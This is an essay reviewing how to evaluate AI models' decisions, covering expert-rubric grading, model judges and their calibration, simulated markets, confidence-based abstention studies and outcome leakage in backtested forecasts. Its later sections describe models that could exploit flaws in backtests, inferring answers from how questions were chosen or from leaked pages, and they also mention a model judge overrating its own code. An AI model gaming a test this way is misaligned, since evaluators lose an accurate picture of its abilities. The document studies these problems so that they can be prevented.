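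The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. It could still have met most of the experts' criteria, because a model that met each mandatory criterion independently 77% of the time would pass all five only about 27% of the time. Requiring all five also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed one satisfied criterion in 20, a perfect response would score zero 23% of the time.

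Maloo defends the rule on the grounds that some errors ruin a piece of work whatever its other merits. One task is to write a performance plan for a disruptive engineer who has already sued a former employer. A single vague goal in the plan could lose the company a lawsuit, even if the other goals are excellent. Experts may also agree more easily that a particular mistake is dangerous than on which plan is best, and many of the mandatory criteria test for predicted mistakes.

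But an expert's reading is still an opinion about a situation with unknown facts. The 48-hour deadline might be a pressure tactic, or the buyer's financing might really expire on Friday. Buyers also sometimes overpay. A careful adviser would give each possibility a probability, but the label marks one reading as correct. A smaller worry is that Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the criteria, and models from those three families took three of the top four places. They may simply be the best models, but it would be worth repeating the test with criteria written only by people.

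### Grading the inputs to a decision

KWBench is close to the decision analysts' view that a decision should be judged by what went into it. The textbook *Decision Quality* (2016) lists six things to check: suitable framing, creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and commitment to act. A farmer who never considers the most profitable crop has poor alternatives, however well he compares the others. A farmer who ignores the risk of losing the farm has left out something he values.

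*Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing the inputs that people and language models provide to a decision, and applies it in two benchmark case studies. A press article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes how researchers graded one such input, lists of objectives written by AI (*Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*). They rated the lists on nine criteria, including completeness and redundancy. Most of the individual objectives were reasonable, but the lists left out important ones, repeated others and included "means objectives" despite instructions to leave them out.

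A means objective matters only because it leads to something else. A hospital might want more beds to shorten waiting times. If "more beds" and "shorter waits" are both listed as objectives, an analyst who adds up the scores will count the same benefit twice and may recommend building a ward when better scheduling would be enough. A grader can find this error in the advice before anyone builds anything. Process grading also works for a single decision and shows what to fix.

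This method also depends on expert opinion, because someone has to say what a good input looks like. The score also depends on how the grader combines the parts. Unell and colleagues report *path overlap*, which is the number of steps that two routes through the guideline share, divided by the number of distinct steps in the two combined. Suppose the correct route has six steps and a model gets the first five right but ends at the wrong treatment. Its path overlap is 5/7, or 71%, which fairly describes its reasoning but is misleading as a score for its advice.

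Good written reasoning doesn't guarantee a good choice. Zhang and colleagues found that on 3% to 9% of questions, models named the correct next step in their reasoning and then gave a different final answer. Jo and colleagues found that models' explanations were fluent whether or not their recommendations matched the board's. A grader who reads only the reasoning would miss both problems.

### Letting models do the grading

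Expert labels are expensive. Each patient took the CancerGUIDE oncologists an average of 46.5 minutes at $500 an hour, or almost $400. Unell and colleagues therefore tried several substitutes, including one that needs no experts. They ran a model ten times on each patient and, if at least nine of the ten answers agreed on the treatment, used the most common answer as the label. Otherwise, they counted the patient as an error. This score largely measures how consistent a model's answers are across runs.

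Across eight models, scores from the consistency method had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores from the expert labels. But seven of the eight had expert-label scores between 29.8% and 36.4%, with standard errors of about four points, so their true order is uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1, consistency had almost no relation to accuracy. A model that recommended the same drug to every patient would get a perfect consistency score. The method seems more useful for flagging answers that an expert should check than for comparing models.

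A more common approach is to ask a second model to rate the first one's advice. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) tested whether such ratings reflect the quality of decisions, using records of 800 distance-learning students at Britain's Open University. At four points in a course, each system chose a tutor call, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload or no action. A model judge rated the replies without being told which system had written them. Atkinson compared the decisions with a fixed rule that used the student's marks, activity and final result.

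| System | Judge's rating | Average agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with retrieved documents | 0.743 | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o with database queries | 0.818 | 56.3% |
| Small trained model, explanation by GPT-4o | 0.849 | 94.7% |
| Same trained model, explanation by Granite | 0.918 | 94.7% |

The judge put the first two systems in the wrong order, giving a higher score to the one that agreed less often with the rule. The last two rows are perhaps stronger evidence against relying on its ratings. Those two systems use the same small model to make identical decisions, and differ only in which language model writes the explanation. The judge still rated them 0.069 apart, almost as much as the 0.075 between the first two, so part of the rating evidently depends on the writing.

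Atkinson also concludes that the judge rewards fluent recommendations to intervene when no intervention is needed. The evidence for this is less clear, since the judge gave its highest rating to one of the two systems with the best decisions. Another system, GPT-4o with structured student data, would be a better test, but its results are inconsistent. Atkinson reports that on day 56 it recommended intervening with 73.5% of students, when the rule called for 29.9%. At that rate, it could have agreed with the rule at most 56.4% of the time, yet the results table gives 89.8%. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs. The trained model's results also come from a different group of students.

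The rule is a weak reference too. It uses each student's final result but not whether a tutor call would have changed that result, which nobody observed. Atkinson trained the small model on the same rule, so its high agreement is expected. GPT-4o had no such training and had to guess how readily the university should contact students. When Atkinson rewrote the prompt to discourage unnecessary contact, the system intervened too rarely. If calls are cheap and occasionally stop someone from dropping out, calling most students might be the better policy. The study shows that a judge's ratings can diverge from a stated standard, but it can't show which system would have helped students most.

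### Calibrating a judge against outcomes

Researchers can keep the low cost of a model judge by checking it against a small number of better labels, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes. The judge scores every answer, and a random sample of the answers also gets a more expensive label, such as an expert's verdict or a measured outcome. The researchers then fit a curve f that predicts the label Y from the judge's score S. In the simplest version, the curve can stay flat or rise but never fall. A fuller version also accounts for answer length, because model judges tend to favour long answers.

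With n answers in total and m labelled ones, the estimated average quality of a system is

V = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Sⱼ))

The first term averages the converted scores over all the answers. The second averages the curve's errors over the labelled answers, with each error calculated from a curve fitted without that answer. This corrects the estimate if the curve's values are too high or too low, as the correction term does in a doubly robust estimator.

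Using a curve fitted on one system to score another saves labels, but it works on average only if the mean of Y − f(S) is also zero for the new system. Suppose the old system's advice turned out well 70% of the time when the judge rated it highly and 40% of the time when the judge gave it a low rating. A new system gets high ratings for 90% of its advice, so the curve predicts that 67% of its advice will turn out well. But if the new system earns those ratings by writing better, its highly rated advice might turn out well only 50% of the time. If its low-rated advice still turns out well 40% of the time, the true figure is 49%, and the curve's prediction is 18 percentage points too high.

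Landesberg and Narayan test for this by labelling another 50 to 200 answers from each new system. With 100 labels, the average error in this example would have a standard error of about five points, so a gap of 18 points would be obvious. A gap of five points would usually go unnoticed, and detecting it reliably would take almost 800 labels. A judge can also have an average error of zero while overrating advice to one group of people and underrating advice to another.

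They tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much, supplied the better labels. With GPT-5 labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. Averaged over all the sample sizes they tried, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the judge's raw scores.

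The estimates themselves improved more. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw scores never contained the true average, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The curve transferred to three other systems: a second copy of the original, a larger model and the original with a different prompt. It failed for a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, overestimating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

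In this experiment, though, the "true" quality was another model's opinion. The results show that a cheap judge can learn to imitate an expensive one, but they would not reveal any bias that the two models share. A smaller test on programming tasks used software tests as the labels, which is closer to scoring by outcomes. When at least 10% of the answers had labels, calibration reduced the error by 32% to 84% for systems that passed the transfer check. In the same test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code.

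Calibrating a judge of decisions would be harder, because an outcome can serve as a label only where someone followed the model's advice. In past records, those cases are not a random sample. Randomly assigning some of the advice would solve this, and a fairly small trial might then be enough to calibrate a judge for many more cases.

### High risk and large benefit

Some benchmarks replace "what should we do?" with "what will happen?", because anyone can look up the answer to the second question. A hospital's records show who had a heart attack, so a designer might label those people as the ones who needed treatment. This confuses a person's risk with how much treatment would lower it.

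Suppose two groups of 100 people each face some bad event, and a clinic can treat only 100 people.

| Group | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Events prevented by treating all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20 |

Group A has twice the risk of group B, so treating the people labeled high risk means treating group A, which prevents two events, while treating group B would prevent 20. Better predictions don't help, since the risks in the table are already exactly right.

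The same mistake occurs when a benchmark uses records from before the treatment existed and labels people "treat" if they went on to have the event and "don't treat" if they didn't.

| Policy | Agreement with the labels | Events among the 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Treat group A | 65% | 88 |
| Treat nobody | 55% | 90 |
| Treat group B | 35% | 70 |

The policy that prevents the most events gets the lowest score, 20 points below doing nothing. Collecting more records would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Crowd forecasts, which some benchmarks use as a reference, have the same limitation when they estimate only the risk.

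Predictions of risk are good labels in two situations. One is when the action cannot change the event. A farmer's choice of crop has no effect on the weather, so the farmer needs only an accurate drought forecast and the payoffs. The other is when treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A treatment that cut every risk by a third would prevent 20 events in group A and 10 in group B, so treating the people at highest risk would be correct.

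Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost also argued in 2022 that the most accurate estimate of a treatment's benefit does not always give the best decision, even when benefit is what matters. Suppose treatment would prevent 2 events in group A and 20 in group B. A model that estimates 12 and 11 is closer for both groups than a model that estimates 20 and 40, but only the second model sends the treatment to the right group. Because errors matter only when they change the choice, they argued, a biased estimate or a simple prediction of risk can sometimes support decisions as well as a proper causal estimate does. This is a defence of using predictions as labels, but a designer can rely on it only with some evidence that risk and benefit put people in roughly the same order.

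### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The records may also reflect decisions that an earlier prediction influenced. Wouter van Amsterdam and co-authors showed in a 2025 paper that a prediction model can still look accurate after a hospital starts using it, even if its use harms patients.

Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment but only 10% would without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 80% survive either way. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 40% survival for the first group and 80% for the second. To spare patients with poor prospects the side effects, the hospital then stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 10%.

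A standard check on such a model is its *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, discrimination rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because the hospital has withdrawn a treatment that was helping the patients the model had predicted would do badly, and more of them now do badly.

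A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival and only 10% of patients survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the prediction becomes 10% and the model is calibrated again. Van Amsterdam and co-authors also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it is useless for choosing treatments, because using it has not changed the outcomes. When a model improves treatment for a high-risk group, fewer of those patients die than it predicted, so its calibration gets worse.

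## Test environments in which the odds are known

A benchmark designer can invent a decision problem and set the odds instead of taking cases from past records. The designer then knows how every action would turn out in every state, and can calculate which action has the best expected outcome without waiting for results or asking experts.

A program could simulate the farmer's choice between maize and sorghum, making one season in five a drought and giving the model a seasonal forecast that is right 90% of the time in both normal and dry years. A drought forecast would then raise the chance of drought from 20% to 69%, above the 57% at which sorghum becomes the better crop. The best policy would therefore be to plant sorghum after a drought forecast and maize otherwise.

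| Policy | Average utility per season |
|---|---|
| Always plant sorghum | 58 |
| Always plant maize | 84 |
| Follow the forecast | 86.2 |
| Know the weather in advance | 90 |

These averages are calculated from the odds alone, so luck doesn't affect the score. A model that plants maize after a drought forecast loses about 8.5 in expected utility, whatever weather follows. The table's fair maximum is 86.2 rather than 90, because 86.2 is the highest average an adviser could reach with only the forecast.

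### A market with a known best price

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) contains three invented business problems. In each, a model has 100 periods to act, see the result and try again. In the pricing problem, it sets prices for one to ten products.

The program first draws the market. Each product gets a cost c between 1 and 10 and a quality a between 2 and 3, with all values in the range equally likely. With one product, and if buying nothing is worth zero to customers, the quantity sold at price p is

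q = 100 / (1 + e^(p/α − a))

and the profit is (p/α − c)q. The number α acts like the general price level. It either changes by a fixed amount each period or rises and falls in a regular wave.

The model does not see the formula, the quality or α. It sets a price and then learns how much it sold and how much profit it made. It can look up earlier results and write notes to itself, which matter because each period is a new chat.

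The program has the formula, so it can calculate the best price in every period. For a product with a quality of 2.5 and a cost of 2, profit is highest when p/α is 3.40, which earns 40.5 per period. If α rises from 1 to 1.5, the best price rises from 3.40 to 5.11. A model that found the right price at the start and never changed it would then earn 15.0, or 37% of the maximum. The score is the model's total profit over the last 50 periods divided by the highest possible profit over those periods.

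That maximum is what a seller who already knew the formula would earn, so it corresponds to the farmer's 90, not 86.2. A seller who has to learn about demand by trial and error might not be able to reach it, and a score of 80% does not show how much of the missing 20% was avoidable. Leaving out the first 50 periods reduces this problem, but it also lets a model lose a lot of money experimenting in those periods and still get a full score.

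The procurement problem has a similar weakness. The model buys equipment within a budget without knowing how effective each product is, and the score uses only the best of its 100 purchase plans, although a real company would have paid for the other 99 too. In the scheduling problem, the model assigns workers to tasks and learns about a few mismatches after each attempt. A mismatch is a worker and a task that are each better suited to the other than to their current partner. The score compares the number of mismatches in the final schedule with the average for random schedules.

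Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, all now old, on the same 12 random versions of each problem at each of three difficulty levels. Newer models generally scored higher. At the hardest level, scores rose by an average of 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 99.6% on hard procurement, so that version is now too easy to separate the best models. When an EconEvals problem becomes too easy, a designer can generate a larger one. Vending-Bench also scores a simulated business by its results, but it has no known maximum score, so nobody can tell how close a model is to the best possible play.

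A low score still doesn't show what went wrong. A model might misjudge demand, or judge it correctly and choose a poor price.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

To separate beliefs from choices, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, compared what models did with how confident they said they were. (This is not the Wang who backtested trading models.) A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. If a model's answer has probability c of being right, the expected utility of answering is

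c − λ(1 − c)

which is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer if it is more than 50% confident when the penalty is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

Regret here is the expected utility a model loses by not making the best choice given its own stated confidence. If a model is 76% confident and the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 10, answering has an expected utility of 0.76 − 2.40 = −1.64. Abstaining would have scored zero, so the regret from answering is 1.64. Wang and colleagues divide regret and scores by 1 + λ to compare results across penalties.

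The study tested ten models on three sets of questions. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average confidence | Choices that fit its confidence | Regret | Score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
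| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The models almost never abstained. DeepSeek's confidence was usually too low to justify answering, and it would have avoided nearly all its losses by abstaining in those cases. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

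This kind of regret does not count errors in the confidence itself. Qwen had the lowest regret of the ten models, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 82 percentage points. Its stated confidence implied that it was nearly always right, so answering looked almost reasonable by its own estimates. DeepSeek had about seven times as much regret but lost fewer points than Qwen.

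### Choosing which contracts to accept

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They offered models a series of programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code worked and losing $1 if it failed.

The researchers set the odds by first finding 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could. They then built 512 series of nine contracts, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Exactly half of the contracts were therefore solvable. Accepting all of them or none of them would earn nothing on average, while a model that always knew which it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract. (The researchers replaced some tasks for two models that came out later, to keep the odds the same.)

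Every model was overconfident, even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more often and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero.

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. They grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far, and found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. These thresholds predicted most of the decisions, so they concluded that the models were approximately rational but had inaccurate estimates.

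They also used the thresholds to estimate utilities. If a model with profit w accepts contracts only above a confidence of p, it should be indifferent at exactly p:

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

With a threshold of 70%, for example, losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. By this measure, every model was risk-averse. But the prompt included an instruction to decline any contract the model was not confident about, so a high threshold might just mean that the model followed this instruction.

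The evidence for rationality is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose the thresholds to fit the same decisions that they then checked, and a low threshold will always fit a model that accepts nearly everything. Their other check was that utility should rise with profit. The equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1, because it can be rewritten as

p[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)[u(w) − u(w − 1)]

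If one extra dollar has positive utility, so does the next, and no set of decisions could have failed the check.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the stakes are the same. A contract that pays $1 or costs $1 is equivalent to a penalty of 1. Wang and colleagues also found that choices mostly fit the models' confidence at penalties of 5 or less, but not at 10 or more. Barkan and colleagues never raised the penalty. A model could use its confidence in both studies but fail to become more cautious as the penalty rises, and only Wang and colleagues' study would show this.

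The two studies also judge decisions by different standards. Suppose a model accepts contracts only when it is at least 70% confident. Barkan and colleagues would count this as rational because the model is consistent. Wang and colleagues would use the payoffs to set the threshold at 50%, so the model would be wrong to decline a contract when its confidence is between 50% and 70%.

The prompts probably matter too. Wang and colleagues told models to "provide your best answer", which encourages answering, while Barkan and colleagues urged them to decline when unsure. In the contract study, the model also had to write down its chance of success immediately before deciding. Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices became more consistent when the prompt included the probability the model had given earlier.

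Other evidence also suggests that wording matters. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. They then added that option, warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was by far the best predictor of which questions it abstained on, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

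In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and one made it abstain every time. So if a model rarely abstains under one or two prompts, that is only weak evidence that it cannot act on its confidence. Rare abstention can still be a practical problem, because users won't test 20 versions of a prompt.

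Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's internal activity directly, by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with high confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% of the time at the high-confidence extreme. This is good evidence that the pattern controls abstention, but it may include a tendency to answer rather than abstain, as well as confidence. The researchers found the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it did so only slightly.

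### Working out what a model is trying to achieve

The penalty test and the contracts both specify what each result is worth. In medicine, a model may have to decide how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues inferred how models weighed these two errors from their choices in four diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

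If a false alarm costs F, a missed case M and a deferral D, and the model gives the disease a probability of p, the expected costs are:

- F(1 − p) for diagnosing the disease
- Mp for ruling it out
- D for deferring.

With F = 1, M = 4, D = 0.5 and p = 30%, these costs are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so the best choice is to defer. Models don't always choose the action with the lowest expected cost, so the researchers assumed that a model chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−expected cost). They then searched for the values of F, M and D that made the model's actual choices most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

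When asked what costs they were using, the models gave answers that predicted between 24% and 60% of their choices. For every model except Llama, the fitted costs predicted far more. GPT-5's choices at its minimal setting matched its stated costs only about a quarter of the time. The stated costs also tended to give missed cases more relative weight than the models' choices implied. A hospital that wants to know how a model weighs different errors should therefore examine the model's choices instead of asking it.

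A further experiment raises a problem for any attempt to separate beliefs from utilities. Yamin and colleagues had reference probabilities for each case, from patient records or from models built by clinicians. Adding these to the prompt should have corrected only the models' beliefs, but the models also became more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had grown. The benefits that the researchers predicted from better beliefs alone had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits, compared with 0.75 when they also allowed for the change in utilities.

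### Searching datasets of known results

A designer can sometimes use existing results instead of inventing outcomes. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven datasets, some from laboratory experiments and some from computer calculations, that give a result for all or most of the possible combinations. One contains laboratory results for a chemical reaction under all 1,728 combinations of four bases, four solvents, three concentrations, three temperatures and 12 ligands, which are molecules that bind to the metal catalyst and affect how well it works. In each of ten rounds, a model chooses five combinations and then sees their recorded results. The program can look up the result of any combination, including those the model didn't choose.

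Akke and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy for finding the best combination is unknown, even though the combination itself is known. They therefore compared five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with standard statistical search methods. The language models did better on some datasets and worse on others, and no version clearly beat the average statistical method overall.

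To measure beliefs, the researchers had GPT-5 mini read each model's reasoning and estimate how likely the model thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination. The correlation between these estimates and how often the model chose each one was 0.76, so the models mostly acted on their stated beliefs. The correlation may be somewhat high because the reasoning often mentioned the final choices, although in 35% of rounds the model left out an option it had rated most likely.

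The models' beliefs were not very accurate. Their discrimination, which measures how well they ranked good options above poor ones, was between about 0.59 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The models had tried only a few combinations, so their beliefs about the whole set can't be expected to be accurate. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the researchers counted an option as good if its average result was in the top third, while the beliefs were about the single best combination. A ligand that performs badly with most solvents but very well with one could be part of the best combination and still not count as good.

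The models also explored poorly. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning but usually chose combinations close to ones already tested. Telling them to explore did not help. When the researchers removed the list of past results and gave the models access to the data only through a statistical tool, they explored more, but their overall results did not clearly improve. As with the contracts, the models seem to have acted on their beliefs and intentions but lacked the ability to form good ones.

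### From built problems to real ones

The designer of a test environment sets both the odds and the utility. In EconEvals, demand follows one formula, prices drift in a regular pattern, and competitors and changing fashions never affect the market. A real shop owner must also decide what to sell, what information to collect and whether profit is the only goal. A model that is excellent at finding the best price in this market could still fail to notice that the problem in a real shop was a poor product.

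The designer can avoid choosing a utility by not grading the choice. Fish and colleagues do this in their *litmus tests*, which measure how a model trades off two goals, such as efficiency and equality when assigning work. They also report whether the model's choices are consistent and whether it can achieve a single clear goal in the same setting. Without these checks, an apparent preference for equality might only mean that the model was bad at finding the efficient answer.

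Akke and colleagues provide some evidence about whether performance on an abstract problem carries over to a realistic one. They gave models the same datasets with the real chemical names and with unrelated words in their place. In the reaction with 1,728 combinations, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand in 48.5% of its selections when the names were hidden. When the names were shown, it chose that ligand in only 5.6% of selections and XPhos, a much better-known ligand, in 63.3%. The abstract version alone would therefore have been very misleading about how GPT-5.4 handles this reaction. Across all the datasets, chemical information helped slightly on average, by the equivalent of about one extra round of experiments (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.6 rounds).

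Fish and colleagues found that models that favoured equality in the work-assignment test also showed more bias towards the US Democratic Party in two other evaluations. Some tendencies may therefore carry over between quite different tests, but the finding does not show that a high score predicts good decisions in a real business.

A direct check would test the same models on constructed and real versions of a task and compare the rankings. None of these studies was designed to do this, and it would be difficult. With eight models, a rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The real-world results would also have to be reliable, and Alpha Arena's two weeks of cryptocurrency trading are weak evidence of how good a model is. Models from OpenAI and Google lost money there, while models from the same companies did best in EconEvals.

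Even a strong correlation could be misleading. Newer models tend to do better at most things, so scores in an invented market might predict real profits only because both reflect general ability. A more informative test would be to train a model to set better prices in the invented market and then see whether it also sets better prices in a real one.

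## Replaying past decisions without revealing the outcome

A benchmark designer who wants real outcomes can wait for them or use past decisions whose results are already known. Waiting can be slow (a harvest, for example, takes a year), so many researchers run a backtest instead. They give the model only the information available on some earlier date, ask it to choose as if it were that date, and immediately score the choice against what happened next. They can also rerun the test whenever a new model comes out.

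Replaying past decisions is difficult because the model's training data may include the outcomes. In the maize and sorghum example, an adviser who knows only the odds averages 84 by always recommending maize. A model that has memorized the weather in every test year averages 90, with no hindsight regret, but the memorized weather won't help it recommend a crop next spring.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through a test's inputs from leaks through the model's training data. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Most research on these leaks concerns forecasts rather than recommended actions, but a model that knows how an event turned out can use that knowledge for either.

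### Training data and searches

For most models, developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which the training data supposedly end. Paleka and colleagues point out that this date marks when answers become unreliable and does not guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. They asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, for the date Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they added a line to the prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. That might have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting.

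A model's release date is a safer limit, although a company's standing instructions to its model can still mention later events. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is less reliable. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that neither this instruction nor hiding names necessarily removes the leak. It proposes checking whether forecasts are most accurate where the model seems to have memorised the outcome, and whether that pattern disappears for events after the cutoff.

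Many systems also let the model search the web for pages from before the test date, but search engines often get the dates wrong. Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the group and limited results to January through September of that year, one page was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize.

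Even correctly dated pages can leak information about the outcome, because the search engine ranks them using knowledge of what later mattered. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model advising an airline as if it were 2018 would get a hint about the pandemic that nobody had at the time.

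*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such leaks are. The researchers took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages from before each question opened. A language model then rated about 100 pages per question for later information.

| Search engine | Questions with at least one page giving a strong hint or the answer | Questions with at least one page giving the answer |
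|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 81% | 55% |

Website owners had updated some of these pages. Others were old articles with recent headlines beside them, such as a 2016 article next to a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. One question was whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, and a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 listed no war.

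The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast 93 events from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The score was 0.242 when the model was given pages without later information, and 0.108 when it was given pages with strong hints or the answer. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer.

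Removing the pages that reveal the outcome creates a different bias. A page that now reveals the outcome may have pointed towards the wrong answer before it was updated, and a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh that evidence. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a stored collection of reliably dated pages with a simple search method that has learned nothing from later events.

Tables of figures need the same care. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 that uses the revised figures gives the investor numbers that nobody had at the time. The DeLLMa fruit prompts have a milder version of this problem because they include later USDA figures.

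### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include the question because its answer was known. But the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if she had died. A model that realises it is taking a backtest can infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

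Paleka and colleagues counted this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and co-authors. One question asks whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. Every question in the dataset had an answer by January 2024, so the answer to this one must be yes. At least 10% of the questions in a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and co-authors are trivial for the same reason.

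If a flaw in the test gives away a tenth of the answers, a model that exploits it could improve its average Brier score from 0.149 to about 0.134. That is enough to change a ranking. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking would stay the same if every model exploited the flaw equally, but some models may be better at noticing it. Designers can avoid the problem by including a question only if they could have confirmed the answer by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be.

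Questions can also be missing for reasons connected to the outcome. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and a researcher who later builds questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, which would have been zero. This is a form of *survivorship bias*, which is well known in finance.

Survivorship bias can make the wrong answer look right in a decision benchmark. Suppose 10% of small companies fail within a year and their shares become worthless, while the rest gain 8%. Buying these shares loses 2.8% on average, so a bond paying 3% is the better choice. But if the designer includes only companies that still exist, every share in the test gains 8% and the bond looks like the worse choice.

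Writing questions from news reports has the opposite problem, because news is mostly about things that happened. One dataset, by Hui Dai and co-authors, includes the question "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the details alone suggest that the answer is yes.

Paleka and colleagues tested how well such clues predict the answers by training a small 2021 language model on the earlier questions in that dataset and testing it on later ones. The model predated the events and was given no news articles, yet it got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The same method scored only 55% on questions that people had written for Metaculus and 59% on those written for Manifold, another forecasting site.

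Adding similar questions with the opposite answer helps, but many questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. Benchmarks built from notable cases may have a related weakness. In every KWBench task the obvious reading leads to bad advice, so a model that learned this could look for a hidden catch without getting better at recognising when a real situation has one.

### Estimating how much memory helped

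A common check for leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that models can fail this check without having memorised anything. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions whose answers emerged at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still failed, scoring better on the earlier questions than on the later ones by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasts.

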